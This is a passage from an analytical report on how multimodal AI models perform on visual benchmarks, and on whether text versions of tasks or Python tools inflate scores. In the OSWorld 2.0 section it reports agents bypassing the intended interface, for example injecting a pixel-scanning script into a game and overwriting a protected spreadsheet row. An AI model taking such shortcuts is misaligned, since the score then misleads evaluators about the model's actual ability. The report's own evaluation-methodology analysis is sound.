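There is strong evidence that the Claude models search in words. Their traces show the search, and the text grids confirm where it goes wrong. For GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4, the evidence is still indirect. The most natural explanation is that they write out a grid and then search it, but they could also reason in words about one corridor at a time, without writing out the whole maze.

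### Results from other studies

Several other groups have compared pictures with text. *Learning Visual Spatial Planning from Symbolic State via Modality-Gap-Aware Self-Distillation* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used small mazes, among other tasks. *Is Visual Prompting All You Need?* (Kaesberg, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used puzzles in which a path through a grid must obey rules given by symbols. *Mind the Gap Between Spatial Reasoning and Acting!* (2026) also used grid puzzles. The closest follow-up to MazeBench is *Lost in the Grid* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026), which tested seven models in November on 225 mazes of up to 10 by 10 cells. Its test is more lenient because it accepts routes up to three times as long as the shortest one.

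| Source | Model | Picture (% solved) | Text (% solved) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rodríguez Salgado | Claude Opus 4.7 | 31 | 90 |
| Luo and colleagues | Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 19.8 | 42.2 |
| Kaesberg and colleagues | Qwen 3.5 397B | 14.4 | 38.0 |
| *Mind the Gap Between Spatial Reasoning and Acting!* | Qwen3-VL-32B | 2.8 | about 10 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 13.8 | 48.9 |
| Zhang and colleagues | GPT-6.1 | 89.3 | 82.2 |
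| Zhang and colleagues | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 97.8 | 98.7 |

The large gap between picture and text appears again in the Qwen models, but not in GPT-6.1 or Gemini 3.8 Flash. On mazes of this size, the best models of late 2026 do little or no worse with a picture than with text.

GPT-6.1 even solved 16 more mazes from pictures than from text, which seems odd if it begins by turning the picture into text. The format of the text may explain this. In *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?* (2026), a Gemini model solved 80 percent of 7-by-7 mazes when the text listed which cells connect, but 16 percent when the text laid the maze out as a grid. A model that converts a picture to text itself can choose a format that suits it. Kaesberg and colleagues also found that their best model scored ten points higher on pictures than on text, reaching 48.4 percent, when the pictures had coordinates printed in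 the cells and words in place of symbols.

When Zhang and colleagues added row and column numbers along the edges of their mazes and changed nothing else, the share that Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking solved rose from 13.8 to 38.7 percent. This suggests that the model keeps track of positions as coordinates, since the numbers would hardly help a solver that followed the corridors by eye. GPT-6.1 also relies on such cues to some extent. In mazes with flat colours and no grid lines, it named the row and column of a marked cell correctly 43.3 percent of the time without the numbers and 88.8 percent with them. That test only measured how well GPT-6.1 locates cells, so it doesn't show how the model plans a route.

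Zhang and colleagues also trained the vision part of Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking to read boards and left the language part unchanged. The training included no mazes, yet the model's score on maze pictures rose from 13.8 to 67.1 percent. On 150 mazes from another generator, it scored 64.0 percent from pictures and 64.7 percent from text. The language part could evidently already solve these mazes if it received the right positions.

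Some mazes are still hard for new models. *Attributing Agentic Failure in Reasoning Vision-Language Models with Interactive 2D Environments* (2026) describes mazes with keys, doors and switches, where the agent moves one action at a time and has to discover what each object does. In a preliminary test, three models each tried the same 15 mazes. They succeeded in 27 of 45 attempts when the picture came with a text description, and in 5 of 45 without it. On a separate set of 50 mazes, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded in 18 of 100 attempts using pictures without the description. Reading the picture is only part of the difficulty in these mazes, since neither model solved any maze with a switch.

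### What switching off code achieves

Without a Python interpreter, a model can still use the reasoning it writes before answering as a working memory, where it can record a symbolic state and search it. A no-tool score is better evidence of perception than a score with code, because the model can't measure pixels and has to read the walls through its vision encoder, but it isn't evidence that the model planned the route visually.

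An evaluator could also switch off the written reasoning, which cuts the number of mazes GPT-5.5 solves from 96 to 15. That drop is hard to interpret, because a person who had to answer at a glance might also do badly. Some pictures are also hard to describe in words. On the maze-tracing task in *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), GPT-5.5 solved none of five mazes without tools, while people solved all five.

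Some researchers are trying to build models that do more of their reasoning in images. *Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes a model that solves mazes by generating video. It solved 72.2 percent of them, against 66.0 for GPT-5.5 Pro and 23.0 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, though its special training gave it an advantage. *Visual Scaffolding* (2026) describes a model that inserts selected image features into its written reasoning for later steps to use. Changing those features altered the model's accuracy, and could also change which part of the image it selected next even when the text in between stayed the same.

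## What happens when a text version of the task is already available?

Two Claude models solved far more of MazeBench's mazes when they received the correct grid as text. A researcher had to supply the grid in that test, but many benchmarks already have a text version. Puzzle designers often store grids as numbers, web pages have source code, a diagram may be a vector file that lists its shapes, and a script can edit a spreadsheet without displaying it. An agent that uses the text version doesn't have to extract the information from an image, so it avoids extraction errors. This is a shortcut only if the designers meant to measure vision.

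### Puzzle grids stored as numbers

ARC-AGI (the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus for Artificial General Intelligence) is a set of puzzles on small coloured grids. Each puzzle gives a few examples of a grid before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In one puzzle, coloured dots grow into spirals, and in another, L-shaped "laser guns" fire beams that bounce off mirrors and change colour.

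People see coloured squares, but the data files contain only whole numbers from 0 to 9, one for each colour. Here is an invented example in the same format:

```
before: [[5,0,0],[5,0,0],[5,5,0]]
after:  [[0,0,5],[0,0,5],[0,5,5]]
```

In an ARC-AGI task, a model usually gets the grid as numbers, where a person would see an L turn into its mirror image. *Think Visually, Reason Textually* (2025) explains that earlier work treated ARC-AGI as a text task because text gives the exact value of every cell. Models that get a 20-by-20 grid as an image often confuse a cell with its neighbours.

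Wen, Wang and Bilal (2025), in *How Modality Shapes Perception and Reasoning*, measured how much the format matters. They took one grid from each of five puzzles, encoded it in four text formats and at several image sizes, and asked a model, mainly Gemini 2.5 Pro, to describe what was in it. They then compared the description with the true grid. Each description started with 100 points and lost some for every feature it got wrong:

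points lost = weight × (cells missed + cells wrongly added) / (cells in the feature)

The weight reflects how much the feature matters for solving the puzzle. The formula penalizes near misses heavily. If a dot has a weight of 15, a model loses 15 points for overlooking it but 30 for reporting it one column off, because that error counts as missing one cell and adding another. Scores can fall below zero.

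One puzzle, a large mosaic, produced scores from −133 to 50, so the averages below appear with and without it.

| Format | All five puzzles | Without the mosaic |
|---|---|---|
| JSON (nested lists, as above) | 86.0 | 100 |
| Columns of digits | 78.3 | 92.5 |
| Digits separated by spaces | 73.5 | 94.7 |
| Rows of digits without spaces | 70.6 | 87.0 |
| Images (seven runs) | 42.7 to 60.2 | 57.2 to 91.1 |

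Every text format averaged higher than every image run across the five puzzles. When the mosaic puzzle is excluded, the best image run averaged higher than the weakest text format. An image run had the best score on the mosaic, even though every text format earned 10 bonus points there for noticing symmetry.

The errors also differed by format. With rows of digits, the model placed a dot one column too far right. With columns, it placed two dots one row too high. With images, it sometimes described a single cell as a block of two or four. Wen and colleagues attribute the image error to the vision encoder, which cuts an image into square patches that may not line up with the cells, and they recommend making each cell about one and a half patches wide. The evidence for that advice is thin. They ran the recommended size twice, and the scores were 90 and 50 on one puzzle and −33 and 45 on the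 mosaic. Their images also had coordinates printed in every non-empty cell, which plain ARC-AGI grids don't have. The labels helped the model name positions but sometimes made it misread colours.

In a second experiment, on the spiral puzzle only, the model wrote instructions for the change and then followed them. The score was the share of cells it got right in the final grid, so any grid scoring below 1 was still a wrong answer. The median was 0.42 with the image alone, 0.54 with JSON alone, and 0.69 with rows, columns, JSON and the image together. Wen and colleagues conclude that the model checks the text and image against each other. However, the three text formats without the image also scored among the highest, so it is unclear how much the image added.

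Studies of ConceptARC, a related set of puzzles, found the same gap. *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023) found that GPT-4V, which saw the puzzles as images, did substantially worse than the text-only GPT-4. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025), the best models approached or surpassed people on text but did "dramatically worse" on images. With images, the models were better at stating the intended rule than at applying it.

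François Chollet, who created ARC-AGI, defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, and he designed the puzzles to need only basic ideas about objects, relations and geometry. The benchmark isn't meant to measure vision, so reading the grids as numbers is not a shortcut. The image version may even be less valid, because it adds what Messick called construct-irrelevant difficulty when a model finds the rule but loses the point by misplacing a cell.

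Hu, Cy and colleagues disagree in *ARC Is a Vision Problem!* (2025), calling the puzzles "inherently visual". They laid the grids out on a canvas and trained an ordinary vision network on them from scratch. The network solved 60.4 percent of the original benchmark, ARC-1. This shows that a system can solve many of the puzzles by processing them as images, but not that the puzzles require vision, because leading language models did about as well at the time.

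The number format matters when comparing models with people, who solve the puzzles by looking at them. A model that scores as well as people when given the text version has matched their reasoning about the grids, but has not shown that it can see them as well as people do.

### Source files behind a picture

A browser draws each web page from source code and keeps a structured record of the page, the document object model (DOM), which scripts can read. Suppose a page shows a seating plan with green squares for free seats and grey ones for taken seats. The source might contain lines like these:

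```
<button class="seat free"  data-seat="12A"></button>
<button class="seat taken" data-seat="12B"></button>
```

A script can list every free seat without telling green from grey. Vector drawings work in a similar way, because the file stores shapes and coordinates instead of pixels:

```
<circle cx="40" cy="50" r="30"/>
<circle cx="90" cy="50" r="25"/>
```

A text file might describe two circles whose centres are 50 units apart and whose radii add up to 55. An agent with this file can work out by arithmetic that the circles overlap, whereas an agent with only a picture has to find the edges first. A maze saved the same way would list the ends of every wall. Reading the file would be a shortcut only if the task were meant to test perception.

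The text version of a task doesn't always contain everything that matters. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma et al., 2026) notes that the DOM holds meaning that pixels can obscure, while a screenshot keeps visual relationships that are missing from the accessibility tree, a text outline of the screen made for tools such as screen readers. Web benchmarks also differ in what they measure. WebArena checks the agent's answer, the page address and the state of the page, none of which depends on sight. VisualWebArena runs similar checks but also tests whether the agent understands what page elements look like, so an agent that avoids looking at them is taking a shortcut.

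Games also keep an internal state that a program can read. *GameWorld* (Ouyang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses this state only for scoring. Its agents play 34 browser games from screenshots, and the harness rejects any action outside the game's permitted controls, such as a call to the operating system. Another benchmark, Orak, converts game states into text for the agent. Reading the state as text is therefore part of the task in Orak, but in GameWorld it would bypass the visual part of the test.

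### Desktop tasks that a script can do

OSWorld gives an agent a Linux desktop and an everyday task, such as duplicating two slides or recolouring the background of an image. Its designers at the University of Hong Kong's XLANG Lab score only the machine's final state. In 2025 the research group Epoch AI reviewed all 361 tasks that evaluators commonly use. About 15 percent needed only a terminal, and for another 30 percent an agent could replace much of the intended clicking with terminal commands and Python scripts.

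One task asks the agent to fill every blank cell in part of a spreadsheet with the value above it. A person would work down the columns on screen. An agent can do it with a few lines of Python:

```
for row in range(2, 31):
    for col in "BCDE":
        if sheet[f"{col}{row}"].value is None:
            sheet[f"{col}{row}"] = sheet[f"{col}{row-1}"].value
```

The agent has to find out which file is open, but after that it doesn't need to look at the spreadsheet at all.

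OSWorld covers computer use in general, and one of its tasks explicitly asks the agent to close a program from the command line, so scripts are a legitimate way to solve its tasks. They become a problem when someone cites the score as evidence that a model can read and operate a graphical interface, which is what many people understand by "computer use".

By August 2026, the public results separated these abilities a little better. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) has columns showing whether an agent received the accessibility tree or could issue coding actions. Claude Fable 5, which had neither, completed 86.0 percent of tasks. It could still have used scripts, because an agent can open a terminal on the desktop and type commands. Epoch AI had already seen models download Python packages for spreadsheets when their harness included no tool for running code.

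*OSWorld 2.0* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) defines more specifically what it measures, calling operating the graphical interface "the central object of evaluation". Its 108 tasks take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. Agents receive screenshots. The benchmark's websites store their state as JSON, but the design assumes that agents will use the sites through the browser, as a person would. Scoring still depends on the final state, now with an average of about 27 checkpoints per task.

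Many agents worked around the interface anyway. The table shows each model's main approach to the 108 tasks and its mean score out of 1.

| Model | Code, APIs or files | Screen | Both | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 77 | 5 | 22 | 0.495 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 15 | 29 | 51 | 0.495 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18 | 15 | 67 | 0.415 |
| MiniMax M3 | 14 | 12 | 36 | 0.223 |

In most of the remaining tasks, the agent kept retrying or changing its approach. GPT-5.5 did the labelling and people checked it, and each model had only one run. Even so, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 got the same mean score using very different methods, so the score alone is poor evidence of how well either model uses a screen.

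Not all of GPT-5.5's 77 tasks involved a shortcut, since code is a normal part of some professional work. Yuan and colleagues also report that GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 bypassed the visible interface in about 33 percent of their runs, but this figure includes methods other than text routes. Opus 4.7 did so in 45 runs, of which 35 involved changing the system and 12 involved forcing programs to close. Each model read hidden browser data, which is closer to using a text version of the task, in 14 of its 108 runs.

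An agent can also make mistakes when it works with the text version. An Excel workbook is a bundle of XML text files, and in a purchasing task GPT-5.5 edited the XML directly. It overwrote a protected row instead of adding the approved purchases below it. Opus 4.7 worked more through the visible interface and left the protected row intact, but it missed an approval that arrived by message.

In another task, the agent had to play Chrome's dinosaur game, which tests whether it can react to a moving screen. GPT-5.5 added a script to the page that scanned the game's pixels and pressed the keys, and earned a passing score. In a separate analysis, Yuan and colleagues labelled the run "Untested" because it gave no evidence about that ability. The label did not change the benchmark score.

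### Text summaries of visual measurements

Sometimes researchers create the text version themselves. Janjua, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Show Pixels, Show Cues*, tested this on six tasks related to BLINK, a benchmark of visual perception. For each task, a specialized vision program measured a property such as depth or movement in the images, and ordinary code turned the measurements into a short text summary, which the model received along with the original images.

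In one task, the model receives two frames from a video and must determine whether the camera moved left or right. A vision program estimates how each part of the picture shifts between the frames. Code then divides the picture into a 10-by-10 grid and labels each cell "left" or "right" by its average horizontal movement. In a worked example from the supplement to *Don't Show Pixels, Show Cues*, a small model, Qwen3VL-4B, counted 93 "left" cells and 7 "right" cells and correctly answered "left".

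The next table shows GPT-5 Mini's percentage of correct answers. In the middle condition, the model received the vision program's output as a picture instead of a summary.

| Task | Images only | Output as picture | Text summary | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera direction | 41.4 | 45.1 | 86.5 | 92.5 |
| Relative depth | 52.4 | 65.1 | 81.5 | – |
| Matching points in two views | 76.7 | 75.6 | 94.2 | 99.4 |
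| Jigsaw | 76.0 | 66.0 | 91.3 | 99.0 |
| Locating objects | 58.2 | 59.0 | 93.4 | 98.0 |
| Matching parts of similar objects | 53.2 | 53.2 | 64.0 | 96.1 |

Janjua and colleagues conclude that models are limited on these tasks by the form in which they get visual information, rather than by their size or the number of tools they call. The middle column supports this, since the picture of the output helped little and sometimes hurt. But the summary also simplifies the task. In the camera task, code has already decided which way each cell moved, so the model only has to count. Qwen3VL-4B scored 94.0 percent on this task, slightly above people, when given the summary and a prompt that included an example of choosing the majority direction.

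Another reason the point-matching task became easier is that the summaries included the coordinates of the possible answers, and most of the image pairs differ only slightly in camera position. A simple rule that ignores the images and picks the answer closest to the original point's coordinates gets 85 percent right, which is better than GPT-5 Mini did from the images alone.

Vision is plainly part of what this evaluation is meant to measure, since Janjua and colleagues left out some BLINK tasks because they didn't test perception directly. Their results are good evidence about a system that combines a model with specialized vision programs, but the summary would be a shortcut if the 86.5 percent were taken as a measure of GPT-5 Mini's own perception. All three conditions included the images, so the results don't show whether the model still used them once it had the text. A control with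 the summary but no images would help settle that.

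## How much does access to code change scores on visual benchmarks?

Most visual benchmarks supply only a picture, so an agent has no text version to read instead. To measure how much code helps, an evaluator can run the same model on the same questions without tools and then with a Python interpreter. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the July 2026 model card for the Chinese company's largest model at the time, lists these pairs of scores for Kimi K3 and four American models on four benchmarks. In all 20 pairs, the score was higher with Python, by 1.6 to 23 points.

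### Four benchmarks with and without Python

MMMU-Pro is a harder version of MMMU, with illustrated college-level questions on subjects from art history to engineering. CharXiv uses charts from scientific papers. The scores here are for its reasoning questions, which require combining several parts of a chart, for example to find which of two curves falls faster. MathVision has competition math problems with diagrams. ZeroBench has 100 questions that typically involve noticing many small details and combining them over several steps. Its designers made them so hard that the models they tested in early 2025 scored zero.

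Each cell gives the percentage of correct answers without Python, then with it.

| Model | MMMU-Pro | CharXiv | MathVision | ZeroBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 81.6 → 83.4 | 84.8 → 91.3 | 94.3 → 97.8 | 23 → 41 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 81.2 → 86.5 | 88.9 → 93.5 | 94.8 → 98.6 | 23 → 46 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.0 → 84.6 | 84.6 → 89.1 | 95.8 → 97.8 | 17 → 35 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.9 → 82.7 | 80.5 → 89.9 | 86.7 → 97.1 | 17 → 34 |
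| GPT-5.5 | 81.2 → 83.2 | 84.1 → 89.0 | 92.2 → 96.8 | 22 → 41 |

The average gain was 2.9 points on MMMU-Pro, 4.9 on MathVision, 6.0 on CharXiv and 19 on ZeroBench. But a model that already scores 94 percent can't gain 19 points, so the share of errors removed is also a useful measure. By this measure, code helped most on MathVision, where Kimi K3's error rate fell from 5.7 to 2.2 percent, a drop of about 60 percent. On ZeroBench, its error rate fell from 77 to 59 percent, a drop of less than a quarter.

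Code made little difference on MMMU-Pro by either measure, removing only about a tenth of K3's errors. A likely reason is that many of the benchmark's questions depend on specialist knowledge, which a Python interpreter doesn't supply.

The ZeroBench scores need some care because they are pass@5 scores, which count a question as solved if at least one of five attempts is right. If a model has the same chance p of solving any question on each attempt, its expected score is

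1 − (1 − p)^5

This comes to 23 percent when p is 5 percent and 41 percent when p is 10 percent, which are K3's two scores. Python may therefore have raised K3's success rate on a single attempt by only about 5 points. But if K3 always solved some questions and never solved the rest, its success rate rose by the full 18 points. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the gains, because it can move a score on 100 questions by several points, while all five models gained at least 17.

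Access to Python also affects which model scores highest. GPT-5.6 Sol led on MMMU-Pro without Python, and Fable 5 led with it. On MathVision, Opus 4.8 trailed the leader by 9.1 points without Python and by 1.5 points with it. Someone choosing a model to read diagrams without tools would therefore get a different ranking from someone choosing an agent that can run code.

### BabyVision

Chen, Xie and colleagues (*Baby Vision*, 2026) designed BabyVision to test visual skills that people develop in early childhood, with as little help from language as possible. They consulted textbooks for children under 12 and standard tests of visual development, picked about 100 example images and searched the internet for similar ones. They discarded images that required much reading or cultural knowledge. Two experts then checked each question independently, and the team kept it only if both agreed on the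 answer and the reasoning behind it.

The benchmark has 388 questions of 22 kinds, which involve telling similar shapes apart, completing visual patterns, following lines or understanding three-dimensional structures. In one question, tangled lines run from a plastic cup, an old newspaper and an apple core to three coloured bins, and the model has to say which bin each item goes into. Gemini 3 Pro Preview got this wrong because it switched lines at a crossing.

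In January 2026, Gemini 3 Pro Preview had the best overall score, 49.7 percent, followed by GPT-5.2 with 34.4 percent. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 14.2 percent. The models ran at their highest reasoning effort, with other settings left at their defaults, which don't include a code interpreter. Sixteen adults answered all 388 questions and averaged 94.1 percent. On the maze questions, the adults scored 95.0 percent and the best model 30.0 percent. On counting stacked blocks, some of them hidden, the adults made no mistakes and the best model scored 20.5 percent.

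Chen and colleagues also gave 20 of the questions to children from a single school. Most of the models did worse than the average three-year-old, and Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored about 20 points lower than the six-year-olds.

Chen and colleagues attribute many of the failures to models converting what they see into words, which loses details such as the exact outline of a shape or which line is which after a crossing. A program that measures pixels doesn't have to make that conversion, so Python might be expected to help a lot. Whether it did depended on the model. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.6*, the April 2026 announcement of an earlier model, has paired scores for K2.6 and its predecessor, K2.5:

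| Benchmark | Kimi K2.5 | Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | 78.5 → 77.7 | 79.4 → 80.1 |
| CharXiv | 77.5 → 78.7 | 80.4 → 86.7 |
| MathVision | 84.2 → 85.0 | 87.4 → 93.2 |
| BabyVision | 36.5 → 40.5 | 39.8 → 68.5 |

Python raised K2.5's BabyVision score by 4 points and K2.6's by almost 29. Without Python, K2.6 scored only 3.3 points higher than K2.5. Most of K2.6's improvement over K2.5 when both had Python therefore came from using the interpreter better, but someone who saw only those scores could easily mistake it for a large improvement in vision. On MMMU-Pro, K2.5 scored slightly lower with Python than without it.

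The same announcement includes BabyVision scores for three rival models. With Python, GPT-5.4 rose from 49.7 to 80.2 percent, Gemini 3.1 Pro from 51.6 to 68.3, and Claude Opus 4.6 from 14.8 to 38.4. These comparisons are less reliable because Moonshot AI ran the Python tests itself but took the no-tool scores from other reports.

By July, the K3 model card listed BabyVision only with Python, although it gave both conditions for the four benchmarks in the first table. Fable 5 scored 90.5 percent, GPT-5.6 Sol 88.9, Kimi K3 85.7, GPT-5.5 83.6 and Opus 4.8 81.2. The missing no-tool scores matter because BabyVision is meant to measure basic visual skills. (Several of the benchmark's designers work at Moonshot AI.)

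Fable 5's 90.5 percent is close to the adult score and nearly double the 49.7 percent recorded six months earlier, in January. The two scores come from different models at different effort settings, and only Fable 5 had Python, so the difference doesn't measure improvement in vision alone. The April scores suggest that Python accounts for much of it. The best April score without tools was 51.6 percent, barely above January's, while the best with Python was 80.2. The best score with Python rose another 10 points by July. Without no-tool scores for the July models, it is impossible to say how much of that rise came from better vision.

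The comparison with adults has a similar problem. Adults scored 94.1 percent by looking at the pictures, whereas the models in the July results could also measure them with code. A fair comparison would give Python to both groups or to neither. Adults scored only 80 percent on finding matching items among similar ones, and might well have done better with a program to compare the shapes.

Leaderboards can hide these differences. In a June 2026 discussion of which model offered the best value, the website LLM Stats gave K2.6's BabyVision score as 0.685 and didn't mention Python. The score without Python was 0.398. Scores also go out of date quickly. By October, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026), Moonshot had a further-trained version of K3, so the July scores no longer describe its newest model.

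### When models mainly crop and zoom

A model with tools can score high without using a solver. *VRIQ* (Khezresmaeilzadeh, Zhong and Psounis, 2026) tested models on 1,500 puzzles like those in IQ tests, such as finding the odd one out or predicting how a figure looks after a rotation. Of these, 1,000 use abstract shapes and 500 use everyday objects and scenes.

In these tests, from February 2026, only o3 had tools. It could crop, enlarge and rotate the image, run Python, and make up to ten tool calls per question. It scored 85.0 percent on the everyday puzzles, compared with 54.2 percent for the next best model, GPT-4o. On the abstract puzzles, it scored 50.2 percent, compared with 35.5 percent for the next best model, Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking. Because these are different models, it's unclear how much of o3's lead came from its tools.

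Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues also examined o3's tool calls on 50 questions. The model mostly cropped and enlarged small parts of the picture, and on rotation puzzles it often turned the image to a standard position. It ran Python for simple calculations, such as counting the shapes in a cropped region, only in some cases. This suggests that the tools helped mainly by giving the vision encoder a better view, and the model still had to recognize what was there. But the most frequent kind of tool call didn't necessarily change the most answers, so this evidence is incomplete.

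Cropping doesn't always help. In *MENTISOCULI*, Zeller, Wiedemer and colleagues (2026) tested tools on Rush Hour, a puzzle in which the player slides cars backwards and forwards to clear a way out for a red one. The ordinary version uses a square grid, which is easy to write down as symbols. To block that shortcut, they placed the cars at odd angles and off any grid. They made 30 puzzles at each of five levels of difficulty.

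Access to tools brought no meaningful gain on this version of Rush Hour. The model mainly used them to crop and resize the picture, as o3 often did on VRIQ, but here that didn't help. This may be because enlarging a picture makes small details easier to see but doesn't provide the exact distance each car can move before it hits another, which the model has to work out in this puzzle.

Another experiment by Zeller and colleagues supports this explanation. They gave Gemini 3 and GPT-5.1 text descriptions of the puzzles, with the position, size and angle of each car and the direction it could move. The models did about as well as people who saw the pictures, though there were only five people, all PhD students, including two of the paper's first authors. The models could therefore handle the geometry once they had the numbers. A program that extracted those numbers from the picture might have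 helped a great deal, but the model in the tool test didn't generally use its tools that way.

The tool test also ran at low reasoning effort, which may have made the model less likely to write longer programs. The result is good evidence that access to tools doesn't guarantee higher scores, but it only weakly suggests that code can't solve these puzzles.

### What a gain from code measures

A gain between paired runs shows that a model did better with tools under the test conditions, but not how the tools helped. To answer a CharXiv question, for example, a model might use tools to enlarge a tiny axis label and then read it. It might read the values directly from the image and use Python only to divide them. Or it might use code to locate every point on a curve and find the steepest fall. Only the third method uses code for most of the visual analysis, but each could correct a wrong answer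 and raise the score by the same amount.

The size of the gain also doesn't show how many answers came from code. Suppose a model solves 90 of 100 mazes without tools by reasoning in words. With Python, it runs a search program on every maze and solves all 100. Its score rises by 10 points, but the program found all 100 routes. Likewise, Kimi K3 could have gained its 3.5 points on MathVision by using Python on a few of the problems or on nearly all of them.

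The gain is also a net figure:

gain = newly correct answers − newly wrong answers

K3's 1.8-point gain on MMMU-Pro could mean that Python fixed 1.8 percent of the answers and spoiled none, or that it fixed 6.8 percent and spoiled 5 percent. In the second case, code would matter much more than the net gain reflects, and K3 would often be using it badly. We would need the results for each question to tell which case is true.

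Finally, the two runs may differ in more than access to Python. In the April tests of K2.6, Moonshot AI let the model write up to 98,304 tokens per question without tools. With Python, it could take up to 50 steps and write up to 65,536 tokens per step. Part of K2.6's 29-point gain on BabyVision may therefore have come from being able to reason for longer. More reasoning helped GPT-5.5 a little in MazeBench, where it had no tools.

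## When does code fail to replace looking?

Python raised every score in the Kimi K3 model card, but tools brought no meaningful gain on the version of Rush Hour with slanted cars. A program is of little use on a visual problem unless the agent can give it a correct symbolic state and a rule to apply to that state. In a clean maze, the walls are easy to extract, and the rule that a path can't cross them is common knowledge.

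Two benchmarks from 2026 largely separate these obstacles. ActiveVision specifies exactly what to count, trace or compare, but its pictures are hard to turn into data. Visual Cipher Bench uses clean line drawings, but the agent has to discover the rule.

### Pictures that resist extraction

*An Exam for Active Observers* introduced ActiveVision in July 2026 to test whether models can keep returning to a picture as they reason. It has 17 tasks with five pictures each, 85 in all. In five tasks, the model counts things scattered across the picture, such as closed loops in a tangle. In another five it traces a path, and in the remaining seven it compares details, for example to find every copy of a given outline.

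*Active Vision Benchmark*, the design notes released with ActiveVision's data, lists the shortcuts that the tasks should block. One is to describe the whole picture once and then reason from the description, much as the Claude models did with mazes. Another is to write a Python program that solves the task from start to finish.

The designers rely on three properties. Objects sit at arbitrary positions instead of on a grid. Twenty scattered dots have 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 pairwise relations, far too many for a short description. Shapes are also arbitrary, and the generator makes new ones for each picture. For some outlines, the distance from the centre to the edge varies with the angle θ roughly like this:

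r(θ) = R + a₁ cos(θ + φ₁) + a₂ cos(2θ + φ₂) + …

The generator picks the number of waves, their heights (a) and their offsets (φ) at random. The resulting wobbly blob has no name, so a model can't record it with a word like "triangle". Paths follow arbitrary traces, which are smooth random curves with dozens of bends.

These properties mainly make a drawing hard to describe in words, but code can still follow an outline pixel by pixel on a clean drawing, however odd its shape. The designers therefore turn each drawing into a realistic scene. A Python program first draws an exact diagram with a known answer. OpenAI's image generator GPT-image-2 then redraws it, with instructions to preserve positions, counts, labels and connections. Coloured regions become fields and rivers seen from the air, and tangled loops become ropes on driftwood. The models receive only the redrawn picture.

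An invented example shows why this breaks simple pixel rules. In a black-and-white maze, walls have a brightness near 0 and floor near 255, so almost any cut-off separates them. A photograph of a hedge maze with dark soil paths might have these values instead:

| | In sun | In shade |
|---|---|---|
| Hedge | 120 | 50 |
| Path | 80 | 35 |

If a program treats every pixel darker than 100 as path, it opens a gap wherever a hedge is in shade, but lowering the cut-off to 40 blocks every sunlit path. No single cut-off correctly separates paths from hedges in both sun and shade, so the program has to use colour, texture or the surrounding pixels, which can also cause errors.

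### Scores with and without code

Three people averaged 96.1 percent on ActiveVision, taking about 34 seconds per picture. Without tools, GPT-5.5 scored highest of six models at 10.6 percent, with zero on 11 of the 17 tasks. Claude Fable 5 scored 3.5 percent.

Raising GPT-5.5's reasoning effort from none to the highest setting increased its cost per picture nearly a hundredfold, but its score rose only from 2.4 to 10.6 percent. Without reasoning, it also scored 2.4 percent when it was not shown the picture, so seeing the picture gave it no measurable advantage at that setting.

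The models tended to undercount, and they missed a larger share in more crowded pictures. On the three tasks that require listing what a path passes, they usually made a mistake within the first step or two, and no run listed a whole path correctly. On two tasks about differences between panels, GPT-5.5 at its three highest effort settings almost always answered "none" and missed every real difference.

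The researchers then ran three of the models as coding agents, each in a fresh sandbox containing only the picture and the question. The agents could write and run their own vision code, and they scored between 24.7 and 50.6 percent. The table gives the number of pictures solved, with the tracing tasks shown separately.

| Model | All 85, no tools | All 85, with code | Tracing (25), no tools | Tracing (25), with code |
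|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3 | 43 | 0 | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 9 | 32 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2 | 21 | 0 | 3 |

(The Claude models ran at a slightly higher effort setting without tools than with them.)

Code helped most with comparisons, where the agents solved between 43 and 66 percent. An agent can crop the template, measure it and test each candidate against the measurements. But in tracing, a program that takes the wrong strand at one crossing will usually get everything after it wrong. GPT-5.5 solved no more tracing pictures with code than without it, while the three people solved all 25. No agent solved any of the five tangled-loop pictures.

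### Errors that the agents did not notice

In one picture, strands connect beads lying on cobblestones, and the task is to count the enclosed regions. For a connected network, there is a simple formula:

enclosed regions = strands − beads + 1

The picture has 77 strands and 68 beads, so the answer is 10. The GPT-5.5 agent chose the right formula, but its colour filter confused the network with the cobblestones. It found 67 strands and 56 beads, and answered 12. The answer was off by only 2, even though the program missed more than a sixth of the beads, because it also missed strands and the two errors mostly cancelled out.

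On another picture, the GPT-5.5 agent's program was following a curve through coloured zones when it jumped to a different strand at a crossing. It then stopped early, and the agent submitted the incomplete route. In a comparison task, a Claude agent's program treated shadows and paper creases as part of the outlines, so the agent counted one differing pair as the same.

In the most telling example, a Claude agent's program for a hedge maze classified a shaded hedge as a path and found a false route between two openings. The agent drew the route in red over the picture, looked at it and described it as "never crossing hedge walls". Checking the route against the original picture is the right precaution, but it only works if the agent can distinguish the hedge from a path.

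*An Exam for Active Observers* concludes that agents need good vision to notice when their code has failed. The paper's examples support this, but there are only four, and it doesn't report how many of the agents' wrong answers had the same cause. The agents looked often, inspecting images an average of 18 to 26 times per picture and running code 16 to 27 times. At least part of the problem may therefore be that they see inaccurately, rather than that they fail to look again. Each picture took 12 to 15 minutes and cost between $2.74 and $7.63.

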